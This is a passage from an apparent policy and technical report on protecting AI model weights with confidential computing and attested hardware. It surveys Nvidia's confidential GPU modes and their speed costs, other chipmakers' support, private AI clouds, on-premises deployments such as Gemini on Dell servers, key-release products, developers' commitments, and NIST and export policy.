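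The weights of much larger models are also available, including the large Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Hardware binding can protect a closed model's lead from theft for those months, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

To stop people from using a published model, an authority would have to control the chips instead of the weights. The chips would need a list of permitted models, because changing a single weight gives a model a new fingerprint that a list of banned models would miss. They would have to reject everything else, including a student's experiment or a hospital's adapted version of an approved model. Whoever maintained the list would decide which AI models people could run on nearly every capable chip in the world. Under a 3-of-5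 vote, which seems cautious for one company's weights, any three parties could make that decision.

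## What has been deployed

By late 2026 a developer could buy almost everything it needed to bind weights to attested hardware, and a few companies had begun putting proprietary models on other people's servers this way. But many announcements about "confidential AI" concern the privacy of users' prompts, which is a different matter. Four questions help to tell the systems apart:

- Do the weights stay encrypted until they are inside an attested accelerator?
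- Does release of the weight key depend on attestation?
- Does a frontier model run this way in production?
- Does anyone besides the model's owner or its customer control the weight key?

### From one GPU to a whole rack

Nvidia began researching confidential computing for GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for it, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 survey of AI chips by the blogger elsiejang1. The H100 was the first GPU to offer it. Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024.

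On eight-GPU servers of that generation, data still passed between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs, which together can hold a one-terabyte model. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a full rack, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do so. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and connecting links as a single security domain. A developer could spread a very large model across the rack without building its own encryption between servers.

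The rack's main processors are Nvidia's own. On a Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD processor, a developer has to trust two makers' attestations and make sure both describe the same machine. TEE.fail exploited this gap. Using one maker's chips throughout might close it, but the developer would then rely entirely on Nvidia. Encrypted links also do not prove that the rack would resist a physical attack, since TEE.fail worked against encrypted memory.

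In July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* described how a Blackwell server obtains the key that decrypts a model's weights. Once attestation succeeds, the key goes to a protected virtual machine on the main processor, not to the GPU. The weights are therefore presumably readable in that virtual machine, so this setup falls slightly short of keeping them encrypted until they are inside the GPU.

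### The cost in speed

Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected system. The figure comes from its own tests of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, stored at one byte each. The tests ran on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs (the HGX B300) and an Intel processor. Nvidia varied the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts, and set each answer at 1,024 tokens. Turning on the confidential mode reduced the number of tokens each GPU produced per second by these amounts:

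| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The loss was 2 percent or less in only two of the 14 tests, so 98 percent is close to the best case. The average loss was 3.9 percent. A service that lost 7.5 percent would need about 8 percent more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

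In most cases, the confidential mode slowed short prompts more than long ones. It adds an encryption delay each time the main processor sends the GPU a piece of work, and the delay matters less when the piece of work is large.

Other operators may not match these results. Nvidia used serving software with several changes designed to reduce the penalty. It also compared two virtual machines, so a company that now runs models directly on its servers might lose some additional speed by moving to one. Nvidia says it measured the wait for the first token, the delay chatbot users would notice most, but gives no figures for it.

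Despite those reservations, speed is no longer a strong argument against confidential inference. Companies are adopting Nvidia's confidential mode even though its overhead is higher than the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne expected to be a burden for FlexHEG, probably because they can sell the privacy to their customers.

### Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon

A developer that runs one model on several makes of chip can protect the weights only as well as the least secure chip allows. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. elsiejang1 reviewed public documents and concluded that only Nvidia appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself.

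AMD can extend a protected virtual machine on its CPU to an attached GPU through an encrypted, authenticated connection, but the GPU has no enclave of its own. This resembles Pattern Labs and Anthropic's fallback design, except that the link to the GPU is encrypted.

Amazon's Nitro system isolates customers from one another and from Amazon's staff. It can also use attestation to verify that trusted software is running before that software receives the key to decrypt any weights. But Nitro's enclaves have historically covered only the main processor, and elsiejang1 found no sign that Trainium or Inferentia encrypts its memory.

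Gekker and colleagues seem to disagree, since they list AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Trainium as available TEE hardware. However, the protection they cite for each chip works elsewhere in the server. They pair the MI300 with a feature of AMD's main processors, and Trainium with Nitro.

Accounts of Google's TPUs conflict more sharply. Two blog posts had led elsiejang1 to think that the seventh generation, Ironwood, supported confidential computing. At an industry workshop in October 2025, a Google representative said that TPUs did not support it yet, and that Google might add it to the roadmap if demand grew. The next month, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs on TPUs, and promised that it would keep users' data private even from Google.

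Both accounts could be true. Google could protect the main processors with TEEs, check the software on the TPU machines and stop staff from logging in to them, even if a TPU cannot shield its own memory or prove its own state. Memory encryption is one of the survey's criteria for TPUs and Trainium, but it is a poor test because the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory during use either. Ironwood does have the hardware root of trust that attestation needs, which is a fixed starting point for checking the chip's software. The representative's remark is second-hand and more than a year old, so Google may have added the missing features since.

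### Hiding prompts from the operator

Apple, Meta and Google run private AI clouds that process users' requests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the company operating the servers can't read them. The user's device checks the server's attestation before it sends a prompt. To protect weights, the model's owner has to make this check before sending the server the decryption key.

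A trusted execution environment (TEE) that stops an operator from reading users' prompts in memory should also make it harder to read the model weights stored beside them. But a private cloud could keep its privacy promises to users while storing an unencrypted copy of the weights on an ordinary disk.

Apple ran its version, Private Cloud Compute, only in its own data centres until 8 June 2026, when it announced that it would also use Google's cloud. The new servers combine Google's Titan security chip, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Intel processors with TDX, according to CIO Dive. They run models that Apple and Google built using the technology behind Google's Gemini. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the service on Google's cloud was a preview and was expanding over the summer, and that Apple was still running its own servers alongside it.

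Nvidia presents the arrangement as a way to protect users, saying that nobody can read their conversations, "not even the system's builders". The project is good evidence that confidential GPUs can support a consumer product in another company's data centre. Nvidia does not explain how the weights reach the servers or who can decrypt them, so the project is weak evidence about hardware-bound weights.

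The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp messages, and rated its lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem. Without reproducible builds, outsiders can't confirm that the attested program was built from code they have read, and a single altered instruction could open a back door. The same weakness would matter for a system that protects weights. Meta has since made some progress on this.

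In 2024, Microsoft previewed confidential inference on Azure with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. OpenAI had already published Whisper's weights, so only customers' recordings needed protection.

The Canadian developer Cohere makes a similar promise for Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate copy of a model to run. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that confidential computing keeps customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. The auditors could also check the same code for ways the weights could leak.

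### Proprietary models on customers' servers

Developers usually protect their model weights by selling access over the internet, but some companies and governments want their data to stay in buildings they control. When a model runs on a server the customer owns, protecting the weights becomes the main concern. Confidential computing offers a way to keep the weights safe while the data stays on the customer's premises.

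In an Nvidia reference design, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code. The developer also controls the encrypted model and its keys, which it releases only after successful attestation. The customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what the system may log. AIGovTool demonstrated the same arrangement in 2023 with a small X-ray model, and Nvidia's design uses hardware fast enough for a frontier model.

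Google's Gemini preview is probably the closest thing to a working example of locking weights to specific hardware. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers at customers' own sites, with Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash. Flash is the lighter, cheaper line of Gemini models, so Google was not relying on the technology to protect its most valuable weights.

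At the same event, Nvidia said that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's systems, with the weights protected "end to end". Nvidia's product page now lists SpaceXAI and Dell as users but doesn't give the number of customers or the models they run. According to the page, Deepgram, which makes speech software, keeps its weights encrypted during inference at customers' sites. Deepgram's models are proprietary but are not the kind of frontier models that RAND worries about.

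These are the systems on the market or in development that are meant to protect weights. Most entries are based on the sellers' own descriptions.

| System | Where the weights become readable | Does the key depend on attestation? | Stage reached | Who controls the weight key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Dell servers | Inside Nvidia's confidential mode | Presumably | Preview, May 2026 | Presumably Google |
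| OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon | Not specified | Presumably | Under way, July 2026 | Not specified |
| Nvidia's reference design | In the TEEs of the processor and GPU | Yes | Blueprint | Model's developer |
| Fortanix's platform | In an attested processor and GPU | Yes | Announced as a product, October 2025 | An HSM, operator not specified |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | On approved hardware | Yes | Public demonstration without real chips, September 2026 | Presumably the model's developer |
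| NIST's example | In the TEE of an Intel processor | Yes | Demonstration, May 2026 | Organisation deploying the model |

The evidence for TEEs is weakest when the server is in the customer's own building, because the customer could carry out a cheap physical attack like TEE.fail undisturbed. Contracts, the customer's reputation and the choice of a less valuable model probably provide much of the protection for the weights. A large bank is unlikely to take a server apart to steal Gemini, but a government might if it bought the same server through a front company.

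The arrangement also makes misuse harder to detect. If the customer decides what the system may log, the developer may never learn that somebody is using the model to plan a cyberattack. The developer could build an automatic filter into the approved program, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for treaties, but would have to trust the filter without reading the requests.

### Frontier developers in the cloud

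Frontier developers mostly run their models in large cloud data centres. Gekker and colleagues report that work to bring confidential computing to production inference is "underway" at Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and at Amazon and Anthropic on Amazon's cloud. This is evidence that engineers are building these systems, but not that any frontier model has moved to one. Anthropic's project is harder because Amazon's own AI chips seem to lack the protections that Nvidia's have.

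On 21 October 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal for such developers. It lets them rent whole servers from a cloud company and run their own software without the cloud company's virtual machine underneath. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the product combines hardware isolation, attestation and access controls to protect the model in memory and while it runs.

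This means the developer no longer has to trust the cloud company's software, but it must secure its own operating system and services on the same machine. Frontier developers have the staff to reduce that software to a minimum, and may prefer a risk they can manage themselves.

Nvidia also extended its confidential mode to more of its large systems, and Google is adding support on servers that use one of them, the GB300 NVL72. Other cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale, support confidential deployments. The only model developer that Sina names as planning to use the bare-metal version is Cohere, for Model Vault. The launch was six weeks before early December, so it is too soon to conclude much from the absence of larger developers.

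### Products for locking weights

Smaller companies sell the layer between the chips and the model, which checks attestations, stores keys and controls when they are released. Their announcements are vendors' claims about their own products.

The data-security company Fortanix (2025) announced a ready-made platform with Nvidia for customers who run AI on their own premises. It offers "composite attestation", which presumably means checking the processor and GPU together, and an HSM that controls the release of keys. As described, this is close to the mechanism behind most of the proposals. Since TEE.fail, buyers have reason to ask how the platform ensures that both attestations come from the same machine.

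Corvex, which rents out AI servers, announced in March 2026 that it had confidential computing running on Nvidia's eight-GPU HGX B200 system, with encrypted links between the GPUs and Intel's TDX on the main processor. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) repeats the company's claim to be among the first to do this in production-ready form. Nvidia had designed the hardware for this, so Corvex's milestone was getting a complete server to run reliably. Whether a model's owner can trust Corvex's servers with its weights also depends on who controls the decryption key and who has audited the program that uses it.

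OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, is trying to standardise the rules for releasing keys. Its Weight Custody Manifest is an open format for a file that accompanies a model and states the conditions for a server to decrypt the model. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique explains how the manifest would work for a company that runs AI agents on its own machines. The decision to release the weights comes before the agent's first request and applies to one particular copy of the serving software. A change in a single measurement of that software can change the decision. The permission must be kept current as software changes and authorisations expire.

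A common format would reduce how much software each developer has to write. It would also let an auditor read the release conditions without examining the internals of a private key server. But a format becomes a standard only when several companies build compatible versions of it, and Siddique acknowledges the need for independent implementations. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. The demonstration can therefore show that the rules produce the right decisions, but not that a real server would satisfy them or that an attacker couldn't forge the evidence.

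Nvidia has published its own blueprint for a key-release system that is partly open-source. A developer could build a working system from such parts today, though managing the keys at scale would still be hard.

### What developers have promised

Developers' public statements about confidential computing are mostly conditional. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under its highest security level. According to elsiejang1, under that level, which corresponds roughly to RAND's SL5, people should generally be unable to access the weights, even by working together. Seventeen months later, Google's representative said TPUs did not have confidential compute capabilities.

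DeepMind intended the level only for the highest-risk models, so this did not break a promise. But if a model had needed that protection in October 2025, Google's own chips could not have provided it in the form the framework described. Google could have used Nvidia's GPUs, which its cloud already rented out in confidential mode, but it would have had to move the model to different hardware.

Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they might be. Gekker and colleagues write that safety policies require stronger security from ASL-4 upwards, "possibly including" confidential computing. A developer could therefore meet such a requirement without confidential computing. OpenAI called for trusted accelerators in 2024, but that call also did not commit the company to running its models on them.

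Gekker and colleagues hope that confidential computing will encourage a "race to the top", since companies can prove their security with attestations instead of asking for trust. The argument works well for prompts, because each customer can check the server that receives them, but less well for weights, because an attestation from one server can't rule out an unencrypted copy elsewhere. Outsiders would need an audit of the whole company to know whether it had locked every copy of its weights to specific hardware.

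### Official steps, and who holds the keys

None of these companies describes giving a weight key to a regulator or treaty body. In the designs that name a keyholder, it is the model's developer or the organisation deploying it. No product on sale is equivalent to model locking.

Attestation is the area where commercial practice comes closest to an outside check. Google has brought in DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, to verify its confidential servers so that customers don't have to rely only on Google's word. InfoQ describes DigiCert as "a neutral root of trust". An outside verifier can make it harder for a cloud company to pass off an unprotected server as a protected one, and it doesn't need the weight key to do so. However, DigiCert is a business that Google chose, and it has no public authority over how anyone uses a model.

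NIST has moved towards guidance on encrypted AI models. Earlier reports in its hardware security series covered processors and cloud software but not accelerators, and elsiejang1 urged the government to fill that gap. The draft by Bartock and colleagues, open for public comment from 29 May to 13 July 2026, adds an encrypted AI model but still does not cover accelerators. In its example, the model runs on an Intel processor in Microsoft's cloud and makes predictions from sample health data.

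The example depends on Intel's attestation service and key broker, and one of the three authors works for Intel. It is plainly a teaching exercise. The instructions put passwords in an unencrypted file and turn off a check on the key server's identity, and the draft warns that storing secrets this way is not recommended practice. An engineer could learn how the steps fit together, but a frontier developer would find little about protecting weights across dozens of GPUs. NIST says its prototype is only one possible approach, so the draft imposes no duty on anyone.

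US export policy could eventually create stronger demand for locking weights to hardware. A 2025 executive order promotes exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to models, and requires proposals to include measures that secure the models. According to elsiejang1, the programme lacks specific guidance on how to do this in hardware. If the government required confidential computing, exporters would have to lock weights to chips in foreign data centres, though the developers would presumably still hold the keys.

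Legislation on chip location deals with a different problem, chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, and would require exporters to report diverted chips. Such a system could show officials that a chip had left the country where it was supposed to be, but not which model it was running, and it could not stop the chip from decrypting that model.
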